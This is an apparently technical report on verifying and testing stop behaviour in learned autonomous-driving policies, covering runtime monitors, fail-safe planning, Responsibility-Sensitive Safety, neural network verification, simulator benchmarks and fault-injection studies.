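Tests can estimate how often a working stop circuit is not triggered in time, as with the misted camera. A mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including ones nobody has driven in. Developers can try to prove properties of either a run-time monitor around the learned policy or the policy's own outputs. Work on monitors is much further along, mainly because it doesn't require reasoning about a large neural network.

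### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers use for safety-critical tasks such as keeping an aircraft stable. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, often too complex to verify, runs the system in normal operation. A simpler, verified controller serves as the backup. A small decision module tracks the system's state and switches to the backup if the system approaches an unsafe state.

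The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. If the simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the module checks 20 times a second, the car travels another 0.7 metres between checks, so the module should switch when the free distance falls below about 32 metres, or slightly more if the car may be accelerating. An engineer then has to verify only the braking controller and the comparison between the free distance and this threshold. The proof does not depend on the complex controller, so it still holds after that controller is retrained.

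*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applies the same idea to ISO 26262. A supervisor built to ASIL D checks a motion planner that cannot achieve an integrity level itself.

Simplex does not transfer directly to cars. According to Bansal and colleagues, nobody had managed to build a backup controller that does everything a self-driving car needs without essentially copying the driving software. They therefore require the backup only to reach a safe state. Braking in a straight line does not always achieve this, because on a bend it can take the car into the next lane, so the backup manoeuvre has to depend on the scene.

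### Plans that always end in a verified stop

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this problem by recalculating the backup manoeuvre as the car drives. The car's ordinary planner, which may be a learned policy, proposes an intended trajectory. A separate verifier then works through four steps:

1. It calculates all the places that other road users could occupy at each future moment if they did anything that physics and traffic law allow. This is a form of reachability analysis.
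2. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car could still avoid all those places. Pek and Althoff call the time until that point the time-to-react.
3. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area.
4. It joins the safe part of the intended trajectory to the fail-safe trajectory and releases the combination. If it cannot complete these steps, the car keeps following the last combination it released.

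Suppose a car at 50 km/h is heading for a stationary obstacle 60 metres away. With the 0.3-second braking delay and 4 m/s² deceleration limit that Pek and Althoff used in their tests, it needs about 28 metres to stop. The verifier can let the policy continue for another 32 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before the fail-safe trajectory has to begin.

Moving road users make the calculation harder because the space they might occupy grows quickly over time. A car ahead that can brake at 5 m/s² may be 2.5 metres further back after one second than if it had kept its speed. If it was travelling at 50 km/h, the difference after three seconds is about 22 metres. A verifier that required the whole intended trajectory to be clear would reject many reasonable plans, so this verifier approves only the necessary part.

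The safety proof uses induction to show that in every planning cycle, the car follows a trajectory that ends in a verified safe state.

- At the start, the car is standing still in a safe place. If the verifier approves the first plan, the car follows it. Otherwise it stays where it is.
- Suppose the claim holds in cycle *k*. If the verifier approves a new plan, the car switches to a trajectory that also ends in a verified safe state. If it rejects the plan, the car continues on the trajectory it already has, including the stop at the end. The claim therefore also holds in cycle *k* + 1.

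The proof does not depend on how the planner produced its proposal, so it works for any policy. A bad policy would make the car stop often, but under the proof's assumptions it could not make the car cause a collision. Pek and Althoff demonstrated this on a test track with a planner that chose speeds and swerves at random, and the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy.

Magdici and Althoff's earlier method, proposed in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, also kept an emergency stop ready, but it checked other vehicles' possible positions only over a limited period. It could therefore approve a manoeuvre that leads to a collision just after that period ends. Pek and Althoff prevent this by requiring a final state that stays safe indefinitely.

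*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the induction to road users the car cannot detect yet, such as those behind a parked van. The car may follow a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever a hidden road user could have moved by then. The argument depends on the car starting in a safe state and on the calculated sets containing every position others can reach.

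A monitor that constantly stopped the car would satisfy the proof but be useless. Pek and Althoff estimated how often their monitor would intervene by replaying recordings of a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier refused approval in 101 of 6,157 checks. They judged 47 of these refusals justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely, and the other 54 needless, mostly because the software lacked right-of-way rules. The longest needless intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent. These figures come from human driving, so a learned policy could cause more or fewer interventions.

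### Safe, as long as others obey the law

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines "legal safety" as the car never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The theorem therefore does not rule out all collisions. While the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff ignore the vehicle behind because its driver is legally required to keep a safe distance. A fail-safe stop at 4 m/s² therefore passes the check even if a driver is 10 metres behind at 50 km/h. That driver would need a gap of about 13 metres to avoid a collision, under the reaction and braking assumptions used earlier for the misted-camera car.

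The induction also depends on correctly defining where the vehicle can safely stand still. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that a full stop is not always a safe state, so a developer has to explicitly exclude places such as level crossings.

According to the same paper, a fail-safe trajectory that brakes more gently is more comfortable but needs more room, so the car switches to it more often. As a compromise, the paper uses a deceleration of 4 m/s², which EU law also sets as the aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre.

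### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns similar reasoning into minimum distances. For one car following another, it assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time and only then brakes. The minimum gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

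or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *ρ* its response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time and *b* the braking it can guarantee. The car ahead has speed *u* and maximum braking *B*.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. The car behind covers 10.25 metres during its response and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs 25. The minimum gap is therefore

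*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres,

which is about two seconds of driving. If the car behind could also guarantee 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 13 metres. Gentle braking protects the next driver in the queue, but the car needs much more room ahead to rely on it.

Pek and Althoff use a similar formula but assume that the car keeps a constant speed while it responds, which gives 35 metres for the same case. They criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules and for lacking a formal specification that a car could check its trajectories against while driving. Their own guarantee also depends on others following rules, but they state those rules precisely enough to compute with. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) describes the aim of RSS as preventing only accidents for which the car would be blamed.

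### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the idea of a safe distance into a limit on each command. It is a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer *h* comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

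For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance *x* and speed *v*, one choice is *h* = *x* − *v*² / (2*b*), the distance that would remain after braking to a stop at deceleration *b*. The condition then limits the car's acceleration to *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1). With *b* = 4 m/s² and *α* = 1 per second, a car at 50 km/h may still accelerate at 0.6 m/s² when the obstacle is 40 metres away. At the same speed, it must brake at 2.3 m/s² at 30 metres and at the full 4 m/s² at 24 metres. A filter based on this rule passes on the policy's command if it is within the limit and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one. The car therefore brakes progressively, whereas a Simplex switch hands over control all at once.

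The safe region must be control-invariant, as Zheng and colleagues call it, meaning that from every state in the region, some available command keeps the car inside it. A suitable barrier function is easy to write for one stationary obstacle but hard to find for a junction with many moving ones, so some researchers train a neural network to represent it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a learned barrier function on a simulated vehicle and found that it frequently failed to keep the vehicle safe. A learned barrier function must therefore be verified before it can serve as a monitor.

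### When an assumption is wrong

All these methods assume correct perception, limits on what other road users do, brakes that perform as specified and a computer that responds in time. In the RSS example, the car behind can hit the car ahead if it keeps exactly the minimum gap of 40.4 metres and one of these assumptions is wrong. The worst-case impact speeds below show how much each assumption matters.

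| What turns out differently | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The true gap is 4 metres shorter than the measured gap | 20 km/h |
| The car behind brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 38 km/h |
| It takes 1.0 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 41 km/h |
| The car ahead hits something and stops at once | 51 km/h |

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view, which is the hardest of their assumptions to support for the misted camera. The camera can miss a pedestrian without any warning, and the verifier could then approve a path through that pedestrian. If the perception software instead recognises the problem and reports that its measurements have become uncertain, the verifier enlarges the space each obstacle might occupy until it can no longer approve a new plan. The car then carries out its stored stop.

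A sudden and obvious camera failure is easier to deal with. The last verified stop allows for everything that the detected road users could legally do, so the car can carry out the stop without new images of them. It still has to measure its own position to follow the path.

Like the hydraulic stop, this kind of monitor needs information about other road users that many end-to-end policies do not produce. If a developer adds a separate perception system to supply it, and that system uses the same camera as the policy, a patch of moisture on the camera can cause errors in both.

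Someone has to choose and justify the limits assumed for other people's behaviour. In their track tests, Pek and Althoff set the maximum speed of a pedestrian at 2 m/s, a fast walk. A child running into the road at 4 m/s would leave the predicted area. Their prediction tool can adjust when it detects someone breaking a rule, but that may be too late if a child starts running close to the car. Raising the limit would cover more children but also make the car slow down for many people walking along the pavement.

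Brakes and tyres rarely perform exactly as the equations assume. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles by a safety margin to allow for errors in following the planned path. A few tens of centimetres can cover small steering errors. But ice can multiply the stopping distance, so the braking that the monitor assumes has to change with the road surface, which means the monitor relies on an estimate of grip.

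Computing time varies because busier streets contain more road users to check. In the recorded drives, predicting other road users' movements took 20 milliseconds on average, and planning the fail-safe trajectory took another 16. Because an average does not guarantee that every calculation meets its deadline, Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a rough, cautious calculation that finishes quickly and refine it while time remains.

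The induction also holds when the verifier has not finished in time, because the car stays on its last approved trajectory. A slow computer therefore leads to needless braking instead of a collision. This works only if a separate module, like Ackermann's, has stored that trajectory and can follow it when the main computer hangs.

### An obstacle detector that engineers can analyse

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the perception assumption with a proven property. They first reduced the task to what collision avoidance requires. The car has to know that something is in its way, but not whether it is a cyclist or a rubbish bin. An obstacle that appears closer than it is causes no direct danger, so only errors that make obstacles appear farther away need a strict limit. The car doesn't need to separately detect anything completely hidden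 behind a detected obstacle, because avoiding the nearer one avoids both.

For this smaller task, Bansal and colleagues chose Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm with hand-written geometric rules. It takes distance measurements from a lidar, removes those that belong to the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. The dangerous error is to remove part of an obstacle as if it were road. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can calculate when this cannot happen. In simplified form, the result is a condition such as

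*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* its distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. If an obstacle satisfies the condition, the algorithm always detects it.

A condition of this kind leads to a speed limit. Suppose it guaranteed detection of every obstacle at least 30 centimetres tall within 40 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² could then travel at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h) and stop before reaching any such obstacle that was stationary. A tester could check each part of this argument, but could not check a claim that a network "usually" detects obstacles at 40 metres.

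Bansal and colleagues deliberately focus their guarantee on obstacles that the car fails to detect, so the proof does not limit needless stops for things that are not there. The guarantee applies only under stated constraints, and the safety layer in their companion design must monitor whether those constraints hold. In that design, which they tried out in simulation, the algorithm runs beside the neural networks and can override them if they miss an obstacle. For the car with the misted camera, a lidar with this algorithm would provide a check independent of the camera. But an obstacle detector cannot predict whether a pedestrian on the pavement is about to cross, or choose a good place to stop.

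### Bounding what a network can output

Bansal and colleagues used classical algorithms because they considered neural networks inherently unverifiable. That is too strong as a general statement, since tools can now prove useful properties of small networks, but such proofs become difficult as networks grow. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

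Most of these tools use bound propagation. Instead of running the network on one input at a time, as a test does, this method takes a whole range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every output they can produce. If the output range lies within the safe limit, the property holds for all of those inputs.

A tiny network shows how this works and why it can fail. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the network's braking demand is

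*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1),

the input *x* can be anything from 0 to 2, and the developer wants to prove that *y* is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Treated separately, they only show that *y* lies between −1 and 2, which does not prove the property.

The tool can split the input range at 1. Below 1, the second term is always zero, so *y* equals *x* and lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, both terms are active and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The demand is therefore never negative, which completes the proof. Splitting a problem and bounding each part is called branch and bound. A larger network may have thousands of ReLUs that could be active or inactive, and splitting on *n* of them can create up to 2ⁿ cases.

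Proving that a car stops is harder than bounding one output. Each command changes the car's speed and position, which change the next input, so the tool has to track the set of possible states through many steps. Any overestimate of that set at one step enlarges it at the next.

The calculation can still be fast if the controller receives a few exact numbers instead of an image. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combined bounds on the network with bounds on the equations of motion. They verified a benchmark adaptive cruise controller with six state variables over 50 time steps in half a second. Four other tools needed between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth failed. However, the controller receives the exact distance to the car ahead, so the verification doesn't cover errors in estimating that distance from sensor data.

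### Braking and steering from camera images

A camera adds thousands of inputs, and no formula gives the image for a particular scene. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) replaces the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce an image for a given distance. A few added variables represent differences between images taken at the same distance. A verifier can then analyse the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one system.

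Cai and colleagues studied an emergency braking benchmark in which a car must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. They divided these starting states into 10,000 cells. For a controller that acts 20 times a second on greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved that 2,669 cells were safe and found crashes in another 3,463 by simulation. They could not determine whether the remaining 39 per cent were safe.

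Those figures improved when the controller acted less often. At 5 commands a second, simulation found 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells, but the undecided share fell to 3.5 per cent because the verifier accumulated errors over fewer steps. The share of cells a tool can verify is therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two controllers.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided every cell of the greyscale version and verified nearly half the cells of a colour version. One of their main improvements was combining the forward calculation with a backward one, which starts from the crash and finds the states that could lead to it. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) studied small end-to-end networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. The controller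 sizes in the table exclude the image generators.

| Controller | Inputs | Network | What the proof covers | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, greyscale image | 1,025 | About 220,000 parameters | Stops before a stationary obstacle from 65% of cells | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Braking, colour image | 3,073 | About 220,000 parameters | The same, from 47% of cells so far | 550 GPU-hours |
| Steering on a highway, colour image | 7,056 | 5,152 or 15,456 ReLU neurons | Fog keeps average steering within tolerance; for the larger network, so do night and low sun | A few minutes per case |

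In the braking result from Akinwande and colleagues, the network's decisions affect whether the car stops in time in only about three-tenths of the starting states, and the network stops the car in roughly nine-tenths of those. In almost two-fifths of the starting states, the car stops in time whatever the network does, because the simulated car slows at 2.5 m/s² even when the network requests no braking. The study found crashes in 3,464 of the greyscale cells, but in roughly nine-tenths of these the car starts so fast and so close that even full braking could not prevent a crash.

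Akinwande and colleagues also found that the more accurate perception network was harder to verify. In about 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a larger network that uses attention, a mechanism common in modern AI models. The larger network's average error in measuring distance was less than half the smaller one's, so choosing the smaller network to make verification easier would make the car's distance measurements less accurate.

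The steering study did not include braking, and the simulated car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour. Its way of representing bad visibility is still relevant to the misted camera. Ghalan and colleagues rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, then varied the image continuously between the two. A number from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the fog, and the verifier bounds the steering for every value at once.

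On a road with tighter corners, checking the strengths between clear weather and full fog revealed a failure that checking only those two conditions would have missed. The average steering error of a network trained only in clear weather was 0.69 times the tolerance at full fog, but 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41. The car left its lane in every driving test in fog. The verifier also did not certify a network trained in mixed conditions, even though that network had passed its drives in fog and at night, because the verifier allowed the strength to change from one point on the road to the next.

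A developer could apply the same construction to the misted camera, with a sharp picture at one end and a fully blurred one at the other, but the pass criterion would have to change. Ghalan and colleagues average the steering error over the whole road because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. But a second without braking uses up distance, and later braking may not make up for it, so a proof about stopping has to track the car's speed and position.

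### The distance to a production policy

A one-megapixel colour camera produces about three million values per image, roughly a thousand times as many as an image in the colour braking benchmark. A driverless car has several cameras and may use a sequence of images from each. Its network is also far larger, which increases computing time and can make the calculated bounds too loose to be useful. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* gives an example of this with a planner that had only three layers of 256 neurons. The calculated set of positions grew without limit, while the vehicle's actual trajectories stayed within a bounded area.

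The traffic scene is an equally large obstacle. The braking benchmark uses only two numbers, distance and speed, and Cai and colleagues warn that computing time could grow exponentially as more are added. The position and velocity of one pedestrian would add four, for a total of six. If each is divided into 100 intervals, the grid would grow from 10,000 cells to a trillion.

These proofs also apply to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained their colour generator on simulated images in which only the height of the sun varied, and no formal guarantee connects those images to the ones a real camera would produce. The proof does not cover rain, dirt on the lens or a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

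Guan and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that formal verification of large end-to-end policies was much less developed than benchmark testing, and that most published driving systems offered empirical improvements instead of formal guarantees. The greyscale braking proof takes 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one GPU, and the developer would have to repeat it every time the policy was retrained.

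## Simulation and track tests of learned driving policies

Nobody can yet prove that a production-size driving network will stop when it should, so developers run it in situations that call for a stop and record what it does. Most of these tests take place in simulators, where a missed stop can't injure anyone. The experiments below mostly run learned driving software on simulated sensor data, unlike the 1,880 evasive-manoeuvre simulations described earlier.

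A simulation or track test can end without a collision because the car recognised the danger, because it drove too slowly to reach it, or because it had already stopped for no reason. A useful test therefore records separately whether the system recognised the need to stop, whether the manoeuvre was safe, and whether the car stayed stopped until it could safely move.

### Tests in which a safe response exists

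A simulated crash reveals little about the driving software if no driver could have avoided it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) used critical configuration testing (CCTest), which calculates in advance whether the car has a safe option. They tested four openly available end-to-end systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) in the driving simulator Carla.

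Most of the tests centre on a stretch of road where the car's path crosses or joins that of another vehicle. The car can stop before this stretch or clear it before the other vehicle arrives. Li and colleagues measured each system's braking distance by moving an obstacle further away until the car stopped without hitting it. From 4 m/s (14 km/h), three of the systems needed 1.9 metres and MILE needed 2.4 metres. When a test began with the car already moving, the car was at least its braking distance from this stretch.

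Going first is safe only under stricter conditions. If the car needs *t* seconds to clear a crossing and the other vehicle approaches at the speed limit *u*, that vehicle must be at least *ut* away. The car also needs room to brake behind a stationary vehicle on the far side. Li and colleagues varied both distances around these thresholds, where the right decision changes from waiting to going. They ran each test five times because Carla can produce different sensor data from the same scene.

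The clearest failures to stay stopped came from InterFuser at a yield sign. The car stood at the edge of the crossing, with another vehicle at most 2.5 metres from it, and only had to stay there. It drove into the crossing in all 150 runs and collided in 122 of them. At a merge, InterFuser waited in every run that began from a standstill with the other vehicle within 5 metres, but when it approached at 4 m/s, it sometimes drove on and hit a vehicle that had started 4 to 5 metres from the merge. None of the four end-to-end systems waited safely at yield signs, although three of four modular systems in an earlier CCTest study did.

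When a stationary car blocked its lane, LMDrive stayed behind it in all 845 runs, which covered 169 combinations of distances at which it could safely have changed lanes. It still never overtook when Li and colleagues removed all other traffic. Its safe waiting in the other lane-change tests is therefore weak evidence that it had recognised the approaching vehicle.

InterFuser and MILE also did well in the traffic-light tests for the wrong reason. Each test began as the light turned yellow, when driving on could still be legal, and both systems usually did so safely. When Li and colleagues tested them with a red light, both drove through it. A policy that ignores traffic lights can therefore pass a test that allows it to drive on.

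Each of the four end-to-end systems failed a case after passing a harder one in at least one type of test. Of the four modular systems, only Apollo did so. Testers of a learned policy therefore need to check easier cases too, rather than rely on the common engineering assumption that a system which handles a hard case will also handle easier ones.

Li and colleagues nevertheless judged that the two groups had comparable overall failure rates. The end-to-end systems had top speeds of only 14 to 23 km/h, so the tests may have missed defects that appear at higher speeds.

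### Why the Carla Leaderboard gives a different ranking

Developers had already evaluated the same four systems on the Carla Leaderboard, which tests a car on routes of roughly a kilometre among 100 to 200 other vehicles. Its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway for no reason and does not restart.

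Li and colleagues ran the systems on four sets of Leaderboard routes and examined each accident. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in normal traffic. Transfuser caused 37 of the remaining 79, and InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive caused 14 each. Transfuser still ranked second on all four sets, because it completed most of its routes and the score does not depend on who was at fault.

The Leaderboard also recorded no collisions at merges for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, although all three collided at merges in CCTest. Leaderboard traffic starts at random positions, so two vehicles rarely reach a merge when the decision is hardest. CCTest creates that situation deliberately. However, the Leaderboard recorded many simpler failures that CCTest's main tests miss, such as driving past a stop sign or through a light that has been red for some time.

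Some Leaderboard tests require a sudden stop. On one set of routes, pedestrians stepped into the road 116 times, and MILE hit someone 55 times, compared with 4 for InterFuser and 2 for Transfuser. Li and colleagues warn that such collisions are hard to avoid completely because the simulated pedestrians keep walking and can hit the side of the car. The gap between systems suggests that many of MILE's collisions were avoidable, although its higher top speed also left it less time to stop.

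### Checking trajectories before the car follows them

Test results like these have led some researchers to add a run-time check instead of retraining the policy. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks every trajectory a driving network proposes before the car follows it. A separate detector uses cameras, lidar and radar to list the surrounding objects. Fixed rules then score each proposal against that list:

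score = *C* × *R* × *W* × (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*L*) / 12.

*C* is zero if the rules predict a collision, *R* is zero if the path ends off the road, and *W* is zero if the car would come too close in time to a pedestrian. If any of these is zero, the proposal is rejected. *T* is 1 if the car has enough time before every possible collision, *P* measures progress from 0 to 1, and *L* is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane. A proposal passes if its score is at least 0.43.

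Passing this check guarantees less than the proofs for monitors in the previous section. A trajectory that comes too close in time to another vehicle has *T* = 0, but with full progress and good lane position it scores 7/12 (0.58) and passes. A plan to stand still safely in the lane has *P* = 0 and gets the same score.

If no proposal passes, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, uses the camera image to choose among 15 manoeuvres, including braking, waiting, reversing and passing the obstacle. Software generates several versions of the chosen manoeuvre and checks them against the same rules. If all of them fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, with at most three attempts. After that the car brakes. According to *AutoAgent0*, this last-resort braking does not have to pass the check and lacks the assurance given to a checked trajectory. In Pek and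 Althoff's monitor, by contrast, the computer verifies the stop in advance.

The main tests used the 200 routes of *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark in the Carla driving simulator that pairs ordinary routes with versions containing something unfamiliar, such as animals crossing or a wall painted to look like a road. The car succeeds on a route only if it finishes within the time limit, without collisions or serious rule violations.

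| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| Check added, with braking if nothing passes | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| Object list also corrected by comparing sensors | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Recovery manoeuvres also added | 83.4% | 14.5 |

The check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because a car that can only brake often fails to finish its route. Adding recovery manoeuvres got more cars moving again but nearly tripled the collisions compared with braking alone. This increase is directly relevant to releasing a stopped vehicle, because it came from letting cars move past whatever had blocked them.

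These gains also depend on the simulator pausing while the language model responds. A recovery request took about 4.2 seconds, in which time a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres. *AutoAgent0* states that the results do not show that a car would be protected during an equivalent delay on the road.

*DrivingBench* (2026) measured how long general-purpose vision-language models took to choose the next command while a real Toyota Corolla kept moving. The median time before a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. With delays this long, these models could help decide where a stationary car should go next, but an emergency stop needs a faster system.

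### Corrupted networks and missing camera frames

Engineers bench-test a stop circuit by unplugging an input and checking whether the circuit detects the fault. The equivalent test for a neural network is to corrupt its parameters or input images.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed two bits at a time in the driving network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Cosmic radiation or low voltage can cause such errors in computer memory. The simulated car drove at 35 miles per hour behind another vehicle in four scenarios, one of which required a full stop for an obstacle.

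Randomly chosen errors caused no accidents. Zhao and colleagues then searched for the bits that most distorted the planned path and changed them at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. Of 400 runs with these errors, 85.5 per cent ended in an accident, on average about five seconds after the change. Errors that steered the car to the right created a hazard after 1.3 seconds, or about 21 metres of travel.

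The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so a random error is very unlikely to hit a harmful pair. Errors found by search are closer to a deliberate attack. A tester who injects a few hundred random faults could miss the harmful pairs and wrongly conclude that the network tolerates all such faults.

Zhao and colleagues did not test a detector that could have triggered a stop. One candidate is a common type of memory that corrects a single wrong bit in a stored word and can detect, but not correct, two wrong bits. A car could stop when its memory detects two wrong bits, provided that the stop does not rely on the damaged network.

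Lost images are a more ordinary fault. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator that supplied the camera images. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, includes real computing delays. They tested a modular system, which used neural networks for perception and planning, and an end-to-end system, PilotNet, which turned camera images into steering commands.

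| System and task | Success with 1% of frames lost | Success with 10% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100% | 88.8% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |
| End-to-end, keeping its lane | 100% | 90.3% |
| End-to-end, sharp turn | 98.4% | 84.6% |

The steep fall in overtaking success indicates that a fixed limit on lost frames would be a poor stop trigger, because a loss rate that barely affects following may already endanger a car that is overtaking. But success rates do not distinguish failures that ended in a crash from those that ended in a safe stop, and PilotNet cannot stop the car because it only steers.

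A network can also plan a plausible path without useful camera input. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested an end-to-end model with blank camera images in place of recorded street scenes. The model's collision rate rose from 0.09 to 1.83 per cent and its average path error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, but about 98 per cent of its planned paths still hit nothing. A low collision rate therefore does not show that a model can recognise when it should stop, because a model without useful images can also avoid collisions when the road ahead happens to be clear.

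Errors can also enter after perception. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the list of objects passed to the control software in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, and compared them with 8,695 normal crossings. Missed objects, blind regions, delays and phantom objects all raised the odds of a collision. This method needs an object list to alter, so testers cannot apply it to a single network that turns images directly into a path.

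### Unfamiliar inputs as a reason to stop

None of the fault experiments measured how reliably a car detects that its policy has become untrustworthy. Some detectors meant to do this compare the current input with familiar inputs, and others check the policy's output for signs of uncertainty.

*AutoAgent0* tested an uncertainty monitor and a detector of unusual scenes as triggers for slowing down or stopping, on 160 of the *Fail2Drive* routes. The monitor used the driving network's scores for its 32 best trajectories. It counted a reading as uncertain if many of the scores were similar or the top two were nearly level. After three such readings in a row, it requested braking at 2.5 m/s², followed by a full stop if the uncertainty persisted. The other detector compared a written description of the scene with stored descriptions of ordinary scenes. If the scene was unusual enough, a language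 model chose between driving on and stopping.

The driving network alone completed 63.8 per cent of the routes. Adding the uncertainty monitor reduced this to 46.3 per cent, and adding the scene comparison instead reduced it to 48.8 per cent. In one encounter, the car hit a pedestrian because the uncertainty warning did not last for the required three readings. In another, with animals crossing the road, the monitor never triggered.

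The comparison gives no detection rates, delays or false-alarm rates, so the cause of the poor results is unclear. The detectors may have triggered too often, too late or not at all. A braking request also took effect only if it scored higher than the network's own plan, so a correct alarm could have no effect.

To measure a detector, a tester needs to know the latest time at which an alarm would still let the car stop. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 40 metres from an obstacle and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 24 metres to stop, which leaves 16 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, for detection and response. An alarm after two seconds is a missed stop, even if it is logged as a successful detection. Runs in which no stop was needed would give the false-alarm rate.

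### Missed stops against needless stops

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many needless stops in a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each drive 12 hours a day, they drive 48,000 hours in total, so one false alarm per 1,000 hours causes 48 needless stops a day. If each stop blocks a lane for ten minutes, the fleet blocks lanes for a total of eight hours a day.

Suppose a car needs to make such a stop once every 10,000 hours, or 4.8 times a day across the fleet. The detection rates below are also invented for illustration.

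| Detector setting | False alarms | Needs detected | Needless stops per day | Missed stops per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 per 1,000 hours | 95% | 48 | 0.24 |
| Less sensitive | 1 per 10,000 hours | 80% | 4.8 | 0.96 |

With the sensitive setting, about nine stops in ten are needless. The less sensitive setting avoids 43.2 needless stops a day but misses 0.72 more necessary ones. The sensitive setting is therefore better only if a missed stop does more than 60 times as much harm as a needless one. That may well be true when a missed stop means hitting a pedestrian, but it is less clear if many needless stops happen in front of fast traffic.

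The same trade appeared when the *AutoAgent0* researchers varied the pass mark for trajectories on 34 routes.

| Pass mark | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 |

With the strictest check there were no collisions, but more than a third of the cars did not finish in time. The numbers are too small to identify the best setting. There were five collisions at a pass mark of 0.45 and two at the chosen mark of 0.43, though the two marks are almost the same.

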